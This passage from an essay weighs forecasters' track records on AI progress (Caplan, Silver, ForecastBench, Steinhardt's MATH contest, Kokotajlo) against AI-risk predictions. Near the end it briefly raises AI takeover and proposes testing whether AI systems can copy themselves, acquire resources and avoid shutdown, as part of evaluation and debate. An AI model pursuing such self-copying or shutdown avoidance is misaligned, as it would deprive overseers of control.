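| 2025: the election forecaster Nate Silver gives AI 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters | The two were nearly level in 2026 |

Caplan had never lost a public bet before, but his excellent record in other fields did not keep him from losing this one about AI. He took the result well, writing that AI enthusiasts had cried wolf for decades and that GPT-4 was the wolf.

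Todd, who reports the researchers' survey, also says that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the recent progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

Silver's forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which contrasts it with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two years. Cowen's guess was much closer. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The comparison was indirect, because the institute had last collected human forecasts for the test in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that ten professionals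 beat a team of the ten best AI systems in a direct contest that summer, but by a margin too small to be significant.

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) released a study in which most experts on biological risk did not expect AI to match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test until around 2030. AI had already done so early in 2025.

These examples are as selective as Garfinkel's, and anyone could make a similar list for the optimists. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, and Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, lists five settled predictions and counts four as misses, including these two. But the site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which may well be less accurate than most.

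Forecasts that researchers collected in advance are better evidence, because nobody could have selected them for having failed. Forecasters in both the tournament and the later panel underestimated AI progress, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier case. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in which professional forecasters expected the best AI to score about 13 percent on the MATH test the following summer, but it scored 50 percent. When he repeated the contest for 2023, the forecasters again underestimated progress.

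This should count against sceptics who are calm mainly because they think AI cannot do very much. Many superforecasters in 2022 were sceptics of that kind. It counts much less against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think people can keep capable systems under control, or against Thorstad's objections to the theorems about power-seeking. Someone can badly underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that it will not kill everyone.

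### When a record should count

A forecaster's record matters most when a claim rests on judgement and outsiders cannot check the reasons. Hubinger did not show how he derived his ten percent figure, so readers have little to assess it by except how good his judgement has been. The AI Futures Project publishes its models, but its dates still depend on judgement, so its repeated revisions of them are relevant.

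A forecaster's record hardly matters when other people can check every step of the argument. Teller's early mistake about igniting the atmosphere was no reason to reject the report he later helped to write, because any physicist could check the calculation. Part of the argument about AI can be checked too. Researchers can test whether training gives a system the goals its makers intended, and the results are equally good evidence whoever predicted them.

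A forecaster's record helps show whether to believe a new prediction only if the past questions resemble the new one. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an essay Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots, AI agents and the rough size of the largest training runs, but most of his predictions about politics and culture failed. His record is therefore a good reason to listen to him about what AI will be able to do in 2027 but a weaker reason to trust him on how governments will react, and a forecast of catastrophe depends on both.

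Much of the success in predicting AI has come from extending a trend and believing the result, which anyone can do. But von Foerster used the same method to predict, wrongly, that the human population would become infinite in November 2026. The method also can't predict an AI takeover, because none has happened and so there is no trend to extend.

A forecaster's record matters more to readers who rely more on other people's judgment. Suppose someone studies the argument for AI doom and finds it about 10 percent convincing, while a famous forecaster says 95 percent. If she gives the forecaster's view a weight of 30 percent, her estimate becomes 35.5 percent. If she cuts that weight to 10 percent because of his record, it becomes 18.5 percent. Nothing she learns about his past should take her below her own 10 percent, because she would have to find a flaw in the argument to go lower.

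Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent when, in 2023, he saw that the tournament's experts and superforecasters had given far lower estimates. Their records impressed him, but he thought the sceptics' reasons were poor, such as the claim that AI could never understand causes. He lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent. The superforecasters' later mistakes about AI suggest that he was right not to defer completely, though they do not show that his figure was any better.

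Forecasters could make their records more useful by choosing questions closer to the dispute. In a follow-up study described on the EA Forum, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about the risk from AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A good record on questions like that would be much more relevant than one on hydrogen prices or exam scores.
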